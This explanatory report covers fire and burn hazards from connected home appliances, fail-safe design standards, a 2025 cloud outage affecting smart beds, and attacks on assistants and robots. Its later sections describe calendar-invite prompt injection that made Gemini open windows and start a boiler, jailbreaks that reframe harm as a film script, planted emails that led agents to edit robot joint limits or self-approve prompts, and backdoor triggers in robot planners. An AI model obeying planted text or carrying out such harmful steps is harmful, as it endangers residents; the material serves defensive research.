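The largest numbers come from a much simpler part, the stove knob. In August 2024, Samsung recalled about 1.12 million electric ranges because people and pets could turn the front-mounted knobs by bumping into them. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) reports about 250 fires since 2013, at least 18 of which did extensive damage. About 40 people were hurt, and eight of them needed medical attention. Samsung offered owners a free set of knob locks or covers.

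LG recalled about 500,000 ranges in February 2025 for the same reason. CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* reports more than 28 fires and at least eight minor injuries. Best Buy recalled a small number of its Insignia gas ranges in July 2026 after one report and no injuries, according to Daily Hornet's *Best Buy Recalls Insignia Gas Ranges for Fire Hazard* (2026).

Some of Samsung's recalled ranges have Wi-Fi, and CPSC suggested that their owners turn on a phone alert for when a burner comes on. Connecting the range reduces the risk in this case, but only if the owner sees the alert in time and someone can reach the kitchen.

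If the burner in a gas oven lights late, gas collects and then ignites all at once. Fox Business' *Gas ranges sold at US retailers are being recalled* reports that Electrolux recalled about 169,500 Frigidaire ranges in the United States in 2026 for this fault, after 62 reports and 30 burn injuries. CPSC's *Free-Standing Professional Gas Ranges Recalled Due to Risk of Burn Hazard* (2026) describes the same fault in 433 Fisher & Paykel ranges, with one minor burn.

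The table lists all seven recalls. The unit figures cover only the United States, but some incident reports come from other countries.

| Recall | Stated hazard | Units | Reports | Fires | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govee heaters, 2024 | Overheating, with a risk from wireless control | 512,500 | 113 | 7 | 1 |
| Whirlpool cooktops, 2019 | Elements turn on by themselves | 26,300 | 133 | 4 | 2 |
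| Samsung ranges, 2024 | Knobs turned by accident | 1,120,905 | Over 300 | About 250 | About 40 |
| LG ranges, 2025 | Knobs turned by accident | 500,000 | At least 86 | Over 28 | At least 8 |
| Insignia ranges, 2026 | Knobs turned by accident | 3,820 | 1 | None stated | 0 |
| Frigidaire ranges, 2026 | Late ignition of gas | 169,500 | 62 | None stated | 30 |
| Fisher & Paykel ranges, 2026 | Late ignition of gas | 433 | 18 | None stated | 1 |

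### Why these counts do not give an injury rate

The recall figures cannot show how many people a connected heater injures per year of use, or whether an ordinary heater injures fewer.

Recall data can't show whether connected heaters are more dangerous than ordinary ones, partly because a recall covers products that already have a known fault. Dividing the number of Govee fires by the number of Govee heaters doesn't give the fire rate for connected heaters that haven't been recalled. A comparison would require counting injuries across all heaters and recording whether each one involved a connected or an ordinary heater.

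Time on the market also distorts the comparison. Samsung's ranges had about 22 fires per 100,000 sold and Govee's heaters about 1.4, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1. But Samsung sold its ranges over 11 years and Govee its heaters over three. If each company sold its products at a steady pace and nobody threw any away, the average range had been in use for about five and a half years and the average heater for about one and a half. That gives around four fires a year per 100,000 ranges and 0.9 per 100,000 heaters, which lowers the ratio to between four and five to one. Counting hours of use would change it again, because many heaters go unused all summer.

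The share of reports that involve a fire varies widely. Samsung's notice has about 250 fires against just over 300 reports of knobs turned by accident, LG's has about one fire for every three reports, and Whirlpool's has one for every 33. Most bumped Samsung knobs probably don't cause fires. It is more likely that people who bump a knob and turn it back have no reason to tell Samsung, whereas a cooktop that switches itself on is alarming enough to report even if nothing burns. The sources also differ, since Samsung and Whirlpool counted reports made to the company, while the LG figures are reports that CPSC received.

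Many near misses are never counted. The owner with the burnt potatoes told a Facebook group that he might not have noticed his oven had come on if he had emptied it. An empty oven that heats up at night and then turns off leaves no trace, except perhaps in a log. The June cases became public because a few owners posted in a private group of about 2,000 members and journalists picked up the story. A database that collects AI incidents from news coverage would include those cases but miss similar failures that owners reported only to the manufacturer.

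Harm from advice is even harder to find. If someone takes a dangerous combination of medicines after asking a speaker, the hospital will probably record a poisoning, and perhaps nobody will ask where the advice came from. There is also no faulty product to recall in the usual sense. Amazon changed Alexa's answer without asking customers to return or repair anything.

Recalls are also slow. Samsung's reports go back to 2013, but the recall came in 2024. Assistants that use LLMs to control the home are much newer, so the lack of a recall that names one is not yet reassuring.

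### Is it all ordinary appliance failure?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that assistants have little to do with the harm people suffer at home. The sceptic could argue that stoves and heaters have always burned people, and that the involvement of software mainly makes the injuries more newsworthy.

The injury figures support the sceptic. The seven recalls list about 82 injuries, of which about 79, or 96%, came from knobs and late ignition. The Whirlpool cooktops account for two and the Govee heaters for one. Knobs also account for about 278 of the 289 fires. A fault in an appliance with electronics is not necessarily electronic. For example, CPSC's *Gourmia Recalls 9-Slice Digital Air Fryer Ovens Due to Burn Hazard* covers a digital oven whose repair kit includes a doorstop, a mechanical part.

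These percentages are rough. Seven recalls are not a representative sample of appliance accidents, and adding or removing one large recall would shift the totals. The percentages also depend on how many people own each product. The three knob recalls cover more than 1.6 million ranges, some of them over ten years old, and a hazard in that many kitchens will produce more injuries than a rarer one even if it is no worse for each owner. All seven recalls concern heat, so they can't be used to estimate the risks of robots that move around the home.

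The sceptical view fits the near misses less well, because in several of them no appliance failed. The outlet and charger in Livdahl's home were working properly. If June's account is right, its ovens correctly carried out commands from the app or Alexa. The fault lay in an unscreened answer and an unintended command, and inspecting the hardware would not have found either. These cases are much weaker evidence than the recorded injuries, but they are the ones that involved an assistant or an app.

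The sceptic is therefore right about the injuries on record, but the argument applies less to the risk that assistants add. A person or a pet has to be at the stove to bump a knob, whereas a remote command can start the heat when the house is empty, and knob covers don't prevent that. Remote commands can also reach many more appliances as more of them go online.

CPSC warns Samsung range owners never to leave objects on top of the range, because a burner that comes on unexpectedly can ignite them. The hazard is much the same whether a dog, an accidental tap or Alexa turned the burner on. A safeguard that limits the heat however the burner was turned on would protect against all three.

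## Keeping an appliance safe when software or the network fails, since 2015

A heater cannot distinguish an unwanted "on" command from an intended one, but its maker can limit what any command can do by using parts and rules that work without the assistant.

### Layers of protection in a heater

During normal operation, the thermostat measures a temperature, usually that of the room air, and switches the heating element on and off to keep that temperature near a setting. In a connected heater, the thermostat is often part of the firmware, so it stops working if the firmware crashes. Even when the firmware is working, the thermostat can fail to prevent overheating. If a duvet blocks the front of the heater, the sensor at the back may stay cool, and the thermostat keeps the element on while the duvet gets hotter.

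An independent thermal cut-out stops an appliance from overheating even if the firmware has frozen or the relay has welded shut. It sits close to the heating element and carries all the heating current, so it can break the circuit directly. A temperature sensor that only sent a signal to the firmware would not protect against either failure. In a thermal fuse, a small pellet or link melts at a fixed temperature and breaks the circuit permanently. Other cut-outs contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and snaps a contact open.

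Some cut-outs turn the power back on once they cool down. A heater with this kind of cut-out could switch on and off all night under a duvet, so a cut-out that someone has to reset by hand is safer. The maker has to set either kind well above normal running temperatures, or it would trip every day, and it responds only to the heat at the spot where it sits. Neither kind will therefore stop a heater that is working properly from overheating a small bedroom with a baby in it.

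A watchdog timer restarts the heater's control chip if the firmware freezes. It counts down by itself, ideally using its own clock, and working firmware keeps resetting it before it reaches zero, say once a second. If the firmware freezes with the relay closed, the timer runs out, the chip restarts, and the relay should open as the chip starts up. The maker has to ensure that the relay stays open, because firmware that restores its last saved state would turn the heat back on a moment later. A watchdog does not protect against firmware that is running normally but acting on an unwanted command.

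A maximum run time limits the damage from such a command. A two-hour limit would have cut the June oven's overnight baking of forgotten potatoes by more than half. The timer has to be inside the appliance because an "off" command from a distant server may never arrive. It also has to ignore repeated "on" commands, or a faulty routine that sends one every hour would keep restarting the countdown.

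The last layer is a control on the appliance that overrides remote commands. If someone turns the heater off at its front panel, a remote command should not be able to turn it back on until a person at the heater allows it. The most dependable version is a switch that carries the mains current, because it works without the firmware.

### Rules for remote operation and safety software

IEC 60335-1 is the general international safety standard for household appliances, and further parts add requirements for particular products such as room heaters and ovens. Its rules on remote operation make several of these layers mandatory. An appliance that can be operated remotely must have an easily visible and accessible switch that stops it. Before starting it, the user must set how long it will run, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle. Controls on the appliance must take priority over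 remote ones. Someone must put the appliance into remote mode by hand, and it must show that it is in that mode.

This last rule would prevent most accidental starts from a phone, since a stray tap would do nothing unless someone had already prepared the oven. But it has a large exception, because the manual setting isn't required if the appliance can run continuously, automatically or remotely without creating a hazard. The rules on the stop switch and the running time have similar exceptions. Safety therefore depends largely on how the maker and the test laboratory judge the hazard. A heater that passes its tests in a clear room could still be dangerous if someone has hung washing over it.

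The standard assumes that electronic parts fail, so the laboratory introduces one fault at a time, such as a short-circuited component, and checks that the appliance stays safe. If an electronic circuit keeps the appliance safe during a test of abnormal operation, the laboratory repeats the test with a fault added to that circuit. If the circuit relies on software, the software must detect faults in the chip that runs it, including corrupted memory and a clock running at the wrong speed.

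These requirements give makers a good reason to fit a thermal fuse. If the fuse and other simple parts keep the heater safe on their own, the software that handles Wi-Fi and voice commands generally doesn't have to qualify as safety software. Ordinary faults in that software then don't make the heater much more likely to start a fire. The standard's sixth edition, from 2020, also covers appliances that communicate over public networks, and that communication must not undermine the other safety requirements.

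IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), the current general part of IEC 60730, is a companion standard for the controls themselves, such as thermostats, cut-outs and timers. It covers their functional safety and the operating times and sequences on which an appliance's safety depends. It also covers relays used as controls in household appliances, according to iTeh Standards' *Automatic electrical controls*.

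IEC 60730 sorts control functions by how much safety depends on them. Class A functions, such as an ordinary room thermostat, are not there for safety. Class B functions, such as a thermal cut-out, keep an appliance out of an unsafe state. Class C functions prevent special hazards, such as an explosion in a gas burner. Software in classes B and C needs built-in checks, and data from other devices must not interfere with it. A voice command can therefore change the setting of a class A thermostat but should not be able to raise the temperature at which a class B cut-out trips.

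American standards follow a similar pattern. The fifth edition of UL 60730-1, dated August 2016, added requirements for "remotely actuated control functions," according to the testing company Intertek. UL 60335-1 is the American version of the general appliance standard, but many products have their own UL standards. Portable heaters come under UL 1278, which the recalled Govee heaters failed to meet.

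These standards test whether the appliance stays safe after receiving a request, not whether the assistant understood it. That is probably the more useful test, because the assistant's software can change every week while a heater stays in use for ten years.

### Cooktops that a phone can turn off but not on

For a few appliances, the simplest protection is to leave out the remote "on" command. People away from home often worry that they left the stove on, and a remote "off" command lets them turn it off. Turning a cooktop on remotely is much less useful, since someone has to be there to put the pan on it, and doing so could ignite whatever is lying on the burner.

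Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) makes a feature called OffOnly mandatory for cooktops "due to safety requirements". According to Matter.js, a programming library for the Matter standard, a device with this feature must accept the Off command and must not support On or Toggle. Toggle reverses the current state, so it would switch on a cooktop that was off.

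The specification also describes stricter rules in some regions, where remote commands to a non-induction cooktop can only turn off the whole appliance or read its temperature setting. The alliance released Matter 1.6 in June 2026 (Sikdar, 2026, *Matter 1.6 Spec*). Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0* does not list the cooktop among the changed device types, so the requirement probably still stands.

OffOnly leaves some gaps. It restricts only commands sent through Matter's on/off controls, so a manufacturer's own app could still offer a remote start. Matter also lets a cooktop accept remote changes to a single burner's heat level, so a command might turn up a burner that was simmering. OffOnly also doesn't prevent a dog from turning on a burner by bumping a knob, although the owner could turn it off remotely.

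Matter treats other cooking appliances less strictly. For ovens, the specification defers to regional rules on limiting remote access. It allows microwave ovens to be started remotely but requires a countdown that ends cooking when it reaches zero. The difference is sensible because people routinely leave food in an oven or microwave to cook later, and a closed metal box contains a small fire better than an open burner does.

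### The outage of 20 October 2025

Eight Sleep, an American company, sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools each side of a bed with circulating water. Some owners also have a motorised base that raises the upper body. An automatic mode, Autopilot, adjusts the bed through the night and depends on the company's cloud service, which ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DNS, the directory that computers use to find each other's network addresses. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates the directory entries for DynamoDB, a widely used database, in separate locations so that one could fail without affecting the others. That night, one copy fell far behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set that was now in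 use. This left the database's main entry empty, and none of the three copies could repair it, so engineers had to do it by hand. This was a common-cause failure because all three copies, despite their separate locations, worked on the same entry.

The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 2:48 a.m. to 5:20 p.m. US Eastern time. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* describes some Eight Sleep owners who woke to find the heat on full and others whose beds were stuck in a sitting position. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes an owner whose girlfriend's side of the bed had gone to 110°F and would not turn down. Another owner could not open the app to change the morning alarm.

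The top of the covers' range, 110°F (about 43°C), is also the burn threshold that ISO 13732-1, the international standard on burns from hot surfaces, gives for contact of eight hours or more. The sleeper's skin may well have been cooler than the setting, and none of these reports mentions a burn, so this counts as an incident without injury. But someone who sleeps heavily or has little feeling in their legs might not have woken up.

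The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* (2025) describes the beds as stuck at their earlier settings. Most of the complaints fit this description, but Victoria Arlen, a former ESPN commentator, wrote that hers kept turning on and off at random, that she had to unplug it, and that it was still uncontrollable when she plugged it in again (Gizmodo's *The AWS Outage Borked People’s Pricey ‘Smartbeds’*). The complaints are owners' posts, and nobody outside the company seems to have examined the beds. The database counts the case as an AI incident because a learning algorithm normally sets the temperature, but the beds had lost contact with the algorithm, which apparently made no error.

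Eight Sleep had some warning, as BNN Bloomberg mentions a report from June of an owner who could not sleep because of a "backend outage". On the evening of 20 October, chief executive Matteo Franceschetti apologised and promised to make the Pod outage-proof. The company began shipping an "outage mode" the next day.

Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, published on 22 October, describes a backup that connects the phone app directly to the bed over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link that needs no internet. The owner can then turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature, silence an alarm and lower the base. Autopilot and the bedtime schedule stop, and the owner can't save new alarms. If the bed loses Wi-Fi, the backup is meant to start by itself after five minutes. In a cloud outage, Eight Sleep's staff have to enable it.

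This is an improvement because an owner who wakes up too hot can now do something other than unplug the bed, but it still requires a charged phone, a working app and someone who is awake. During the outage, one owner asked for the bed's physical buttons to control the temperature offline. ETV Bharat's *This AI-Powered Smart Bed Monitors Your Health And Controls Your Sleep Temperature* (2026) reports that the Pod 5 has three buttons on each side, including two for temperature. If these buttons work without a connection, they are a better safeguard than the app, because a half-asleep person can find them in the dark.

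### Faulty firmware

Bluetooth control doesn't help if the bed's own software fails. In late 2026, dozens of owners reported that their Pods had become hot, malfunctioned and then stopped responding, according to Engadget's *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs*. Eight Sleep confirmed a firmware fault in some third- and fourth-generation hubs, which heat and cool the water, and offered free repairs or replacements. Complaints had started in October, and owners blamed the latest update (Xataka's *Una actualización de software deja KO algunas fundas inteligentes de colchones*).

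These same generations of the Pod had received their backup for cloud outages as a firmware update, so the backup depended on the firmware, which was the part that failed. An independent cut-out in the water circuit could have limited how hot the hubs got, although it would not have kept them working.

*Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs* (Chen, 2026) describes another company's faulty update, which disabled the hubs of a connected lighting system. A disabled lighting hub is mostly a nuisance if the wall switches still work. A failed update is more dangerous in an appliance that can stop responding while its heat is on, so the firmware should turn the heat off before installing an update and leave it off after the restart. Matter's lighting controls instead return a device to its previous state when it restarts after an update, which suits a lamp but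 not a heater.

### Holding the last command or returning to a safe state

When an appliance loses contact with its controller, it can keep carrying out its last command or switch to a state the maker chose in advance. Keeping the last command avoids disruption when home Wi-Fi drops out, which happens often but usually lasts only a minute or two. A heater that turned off each time would annoy its owner. Keeping the last command is also safer for central heating in winter, because losing heat whenever the internet failed could harm an elderly resident or burst the pipes.

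Continuing to follow the last command is harder to defend for a bed or a portable heater. That command may have made sense only because the maker expected another one to follow. Autopilot might warm a bed for an hour and then cool it, but if the connection fails in between, the bed stays warm all night. An appliance that runs a program from the cloud should at least store the rest of the program locally, including the step that ends the heating.

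A compromise is to give each command an expiry time. Suppose a heater treats "on" as valid for 30 minutes and the assistant renews it every ten. A two-minute dropout then has no effect. In an outage as long as the one in October 2025, the heater would turn itself off within half an hour instead of running for over 14 hours. Wireless stop controls in factories work on a similar principle but with a much shorter delay. A heater can have a longer one because it usually takes longer to hurt someone than a robot arm does. The heater would still need a maximum run time, because a server could keep renewing a command that nobody wanted.

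One appliance may need both approaches. The heating in an Eight Sleep bed could return to a neutral temperature after a short delay, since the worst result is a cooler bed. The motorised base should probably stay where it is, because some people sleep with their upper body raised for reflux or breathing trouble, and a base that moved without warning could trap a child's or a pet's limbs. It needs a local control for lowering it.

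Eight Sleep's published design gives the owner manual control and describes no automatic return to a neutral temperature. Customers may prefer this because a bed that cools down during a winter night is unpleasant. However, overheating could cause more harm than cooling. A cold person wakes up and fetches a blanket, but a burn from moderate heat develops slowly and may not wake someone who is sedated or has nerve damage.

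### When cutting the power does harm

Turning a heater off at the wall is almost always safe, but cutting power to other household devices can flood a basement or leave someone stranded on the stairs. The table gives a reasonable design for six of them, though not all products on sale behave this way.

| Device | If the connection fails | If the power fails | When the power returns |
|---|---|---|---|
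| Portable heater | Turn off after a delay | Off is the safe state | Stay off until someone starts it |
| Freezer | Keep cooling to the set temperature | Sound a battery-powered alarm, because food will thaw | Start again by itself |
| Door lock | Keep working by hand | Stay locked from outside but open from inside | Keep its position |
| Smoke alarm | Keep detecting smoke and sounding | Run on a battery | Keep working and report any fault |
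| Sump pump | Keep pumping when the water rises | Switch to a battery or a backup pump | Start again by itself |
| Stairlift | Keep working from the controls on the chair | Hold with a brake, then use a battery to reach a landing | Stay still until the user presses a control |

When a freezer loses power, its owner has some time to act, but the danger is that nobody notices. American food-safety advice is that a full freezer keeps food frozen for about 48 hours if the door stays shut, and a half-full one for about 24. An AI agent told to save electricity could turn off a smart plug in the garage because it had no indication that a freezer was connected. This harm is plausible but has not been observed, and an owner can avoid it by not putting the freezer on a smart plug. Matter 1.6 added an optional temperature alarm for refrigerated cabinets, according to Matterbridge, but an alarm powered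 through the same plug would lose power along with the freezer.

A smoke alarm can fail without anyone noticing, so it has to report its own condition. *Supported Device Types*, part of a handbook for Matter, describes alarms that warn of hardware faults and a critically low battery. Under Matter 1.6 they can also report that someone has taken them off the ceiling (IoT M2M Council's *Matter 1.6 eases network administration*). People do this when cooking sets the alarm off, and may forget to put it back.

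A connected lock and its internet link can fail separately. The Nest Connect, which links one model of Yale lock to Google's app, has a backup battery that lasts up to 12 hours, according to Google's *Troubleshoot offline or disconnected Nest Connect*. After that, the app can't reach the lock, but the lock has its own batteries. In a fire, it matters most that the inside handle works mechanically, without a battery, app or code.

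A sump pump removes groundwater from a pit in the basement, and it is most likely to lose power during the storm that fills the pit. A pump that needed a command from the cloud would be useless then, so a float switch in the pit should turn it on. If the basement floods anyway and water reaches the sockets, electricity becomes the main danger. Someone standing in a dry place then has to disconnect the power, even though this also stops the pump.

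## Attackers who reach heaters, windows and robots through the assistant, since 2017

Someone may also send a heater the wrong command on purpose. An attacker can do this by getting a command to the assistant, without breaking into the heater.

### Ultrasound and laser light

Early attacks targeted the microphone. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China gave commands to voice assistants using ultrasound, which people can't hear. The microphones turned it into a signal that the assistants recognised as speech. In 2019, a Japanese and American team did the same with a laser, because microphones also respond to light whose brightness changes rapidly. The laser worked from as far as 110 metres, compared with about two metres for the ultrasound, but it needed a clear line to the microphone.

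In both cases the speech recognition worked correctly, but the assistants accepted a command without checking who had given it. The attacker still had to be near the house or in sight of it, which was no longer necessary once assistants could read email and calendars.

### A calendar entry that opened the windows

Prompt injection occurs when a large language model (LLM) treats a third party's text as an instruction from its user. The model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and anything the assistant has looked up as one run of text, with no fixed separation between commands and other content. It has learned from training which parts to obey, and an outsider can write a calendar appointment title that resembles those parts. An ordinary calendar program would display the same title without ever treating it as a command.

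In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used prompt injection against three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They describe 14 attack scenarios in five classes. An attacker could plant text that distorted a single conversation, for example by making the assistant read out abuse, or that changed the assistant's long-term memory. An attacker could also misuse the agent that read the text, for example by making the calendar agent delete appointments, or trigger a different agent, such as the one that controls the home. On Android phones, an attacker could open other apps, including Zoom, which then streamed video of the user.

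For the attacks on the home, the researchers sent the user a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming appointments. After the user sent an ordinary reply, Gemini opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights, and the user had no reason to connect this with an appointment.

Google had already tried to isolate its agents from one another. Only the coordinating model could start an agent, and each agent's working material stayed private. But the calendar agent had to pass its results, including the planted title, to the coordinating model. The coordinating model then started the home agent, as the design allowed.

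The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The stricter settings make attacks by strangers harder, but Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a coworker or a former friend.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so this is a demonstration, but a strong one because they used assistants that Google offered to the public at the time.

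### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario's impact rating is the worst of its ratings for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Its likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunities, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and what the victim has to do. A table then combines the two ratings into a risk level.

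The calendar attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 based on the researchers' description, an average of 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The rating therefore means that the attack is easy to carry out, and is not an estimate of how many households will suffer one.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although they rate ten of their 14 scenarios in that range, or 71%. Three of the ten involve devices in the home, and most of the others concern privacy. Even opening a window is rated critical because of privacy, since someone could photograph the resident through it. On safety alone, where the concern was burglary, it would have been rated "very high", one level lower.

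The boiler and the lights both rated "high", with the same moderate score for safety. This seems fair for a boiler that has its own thermostat and safety valve. A portable heater with bedding against it would deserve a worse score, so the figures don't apply to every heating device.

### What Google changed

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google responded with better detection of planted instructions, stricter handling of web links and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that these actions include controlling devices. The researchers presented the attacks publicly that August, after Google had deployed its fixes. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

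Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain with five defences in place, including confirmation and better isolation between agents. They judged that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". If an attacker needed slightly less, raising any one of the six scores by a point, the risk from the window would return from medium to high. They based the reduction on their judgement of future attackers rather than on attacks against a protected assistant.

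### Talking a robot out of its refusal

Chatbots usually refuse to help someone hurt a person, but this does not reliably protect people from robots that run on the same models. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin School, describes tests in which robots refused direct orders to hit someone but complied when the request was presented as part of a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to leave an explosive.

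Barez calls this recent research. He co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* article that argues robots need safeguards that take account of their surroundings. But the robot experiments come from earlier work that the article cites, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

In *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi describes RoboPAIR, a program built by researchers that uses one language model to keep rewording a harmful request until the robot's model accepts it. The researchers tried it on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Jackal robot and a simulator for self-driving cars. Within days it reached a 100% success rate against all three. Choi doesn't give the number of trials, and the simulator could not have hurt anyone, so the figure mainly shows that none of the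 three systems had an effective defence.

An attacker may not need to disguise a harmful request. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models harmful instructions in a test called RoboHarm. The models refused 73% of the requests as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. On the physical robot, six models that steered the robot's hands refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three models that controlled the joints directly refused in 41% of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

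ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* describes a RoboHarm experiment that tested three systems on five hazards, with 20 trials of each combination. The models sometimes missed the hazard, sometimes named it without working out the consequences, and sometimes recognised it and acted anyway. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 times to stab a realistic doll, but refused at most once in 80 trials with less obvious hazards. GPT-6 Astra refused to stab the doll only once. When told to push a screwdriver into a toaster, the two models succeeded in only six and seven of their 20 trials because they handled the robot clumsily, a protection that will disappear as robots become more skilful.

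### Planted text and a robot arm

RoboPAIR and RoboHarm both involve someone giving the robot a harmful request, but prompt injection can work even when the user's request is harmless. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which write and run their own programs. The agents controlled a robot arm and could also read emails, files and software updates.

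Sun and Zhang evaluated three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on 36 tasks. Attacks with planted text succeeded in nine or ten of 11 tasks (82% to 91%), so the differences between models mean little. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, with or without planted text.

All the attacks with planted text took place in simulation. On a real robot arm, the researchers ran five other tasks once each with GPT-6 Astra, and it produced the harmful result every time. In one, it tipped water over a bare circuit board.

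In one simulated attack, an email falsely stated how far one of a robot arm's joints could turn, and the agent changed the limit in the robot's configuration file from 320 degrees to 40. This change restricts the arm more than it endangers anyone, but the agent could presumably raise a limit in the same way. The new value stays in force for later tasks. Sun and Zhang counted the attack as a success once the file had changed, even if the arm didn't move.

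### A trigger hidden in the planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, describes another attack, carried out before the robot went into use. The team targeted the planner, the software that turns a request into a list of steps. They altered a small set of values that adapts the main language model to a particular robot's work, leaving the model itself unchanged, so that a chosen word in a request would make the planner produce a harmful plan.

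They tried this on seven models, with two trigger words each. When a trigger was present, the planner wrote out all the harmful steps at least 97% of the time. Without one, at least 99.4% of its responses were correct, so an owner could use the robot for months without noticing anything wrong. These percentages are for written plans. The largest model tested had about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

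Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a compromised planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base. When they asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger in the request, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to attack a toy hand. The demonstration showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but they report no number of trials or success rate.

A backdoor attack is harder to carry out than one that uses a calendar invitation, because the attacker has to supply the training data or get access to the tuning process, and the trigger then has to appear in a request. For a household, the main risk is probably a robot or robot add-on from a supplier that an attacker has infiltrated.

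### A partner or former partner with a login

Some attackers already have an account, so they don't need to trick the system. A partner who installed the thermostat, locks and lights may still control them after moving out. In 2018, *The New York Times* interviewed domestic abuse victims, lawyers and shelter workers who described this. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off, and the code for another's front door changed every day. These interviews don't establish how common such abuse is.

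The harm can be physical as well as psychological. Someone who turns off another person's heating on a winter night, or locks them out, can endanger their health with commands that would be harmless from anyone else. An assistant cannot recognise the threat in a request to turn the heating down to 12°C.

Changing the password can shut an abuser out, but the abuser may notice at once and become violent. Domestic-abuse organisations can help a victim plan for that before making the change. A former partner who has lost their account could still get back into the home system through prompt injection, because they are likely to be a known sender in the victim's calendar.

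Makers can help by keeping a log that everyone in the household can see and no single user can erase, showing who has access and which account sent each command. They could also let a person in the home reset a device by hand, although an abuser who still lives there can use the reset too. A control on the appliance that overrides remote commands is simpler, because it lets someone turn the heating back on without first settling who owns the account.

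### Using a second model as a guard

The usual software defence is to have another model look for signs of an attack. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes members of the MuTRAP team, uses a second model to check each step of a robot's plan and remember the earlier ones. Putting a box in the bin is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in the box. One of the researchers called the system "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

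PROTEA assumes that the second model is trustworthy. In a simpler version that judged a whole plan at once, at least 90% of flagged plans were harmful, but some models missed a large share of the harmful ones.

Enforcing the rules with ordinary software doesn't solve this if a model writes them. *RoboGuard*, a safeguard for robots, uses ordinary software to enforce rules written by a model. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports that every harmful plan that got past it did so because the model had written a faulty rule. This design is open to common-cause failure, since a model that misunderstands a hazard can produce both a bad plan and a rule that permits it.

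Robey and colleagues recommend explicit rules for the model, training on safety data, and checks at several stages of the system. The rules and training make mistakes less frequent but still rely on the model. Barez goes further and calls for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

### Defences that work when the model is fooled

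Requiring the user's confirmation can stop a fooled model from acting, provided that software separate from the model requests it. If the model asks in the chat, planted text may change the question or make the model act as if the user has already agreed. Having the phone show the actual command, such as "open bedroom window", and wait for a tap is safer. People tap without reading if they see too many requests, so the phone should show them only for actions that could hurt someone.

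A robot can also bypass a confirmation prompt by approving it itself. In one of Sun and Zhang's scenarios, an email asks the agent to press Enter on a keyboard while a window offering to install malicious software is open. The computer treats the robot's keypress as the user's approval. A household robot could do the same with an unlocked tablet, so confirmation for a robot should require something it cannot supply, such as the owner's fingerprint.

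Nassi and colleagues also suggest tracking where text comes from. Once the assistant has read an outside email or invitation, its software can block device commands for the rest of the conversation unless the user confirms them. The software doesn't have to recognise an attack, but the user needs an extra tap to confirm harmless requests, such as warming the house before the last appointment of the day ends.

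Permissions are even stronger when software outside the model enforces them. A model cannot open a window that the owner never gave it access to, however convincing the planted text is. Separating permission to read mail from permission to control the home helps for the same reason. Gemini's coordinating model, however, had access to agents for both tasks, which allowed the calendar attack to succeed.

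Limits inside the device are the last barrier. A heater's cut-out and maximum run time apply whether the owner or an attacker sent the command. A robot's limits on speed, force and reach have to be in a separate controller that the agent cannot edit, unlike the configuration file in Sun and Zhang's test. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a related method in which software predicts the outcome of an instruction and rejects the instruction if the robot would leave a range of states already verified as safe.

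The table compares these defences against planted text and against an abuser with a login.

| Defence | Planted text fools the model | An abuser has a valid login |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Unreliable | Little use, because the command looks ordinary |
| A second model as a guard | May be fooled as well | Little use |
| Confirmation through separate software | Works if the user reads the request | Fails, because the abuser confirms it |
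| No permission to control the device | Works | Works once someone removes the abuser's access |
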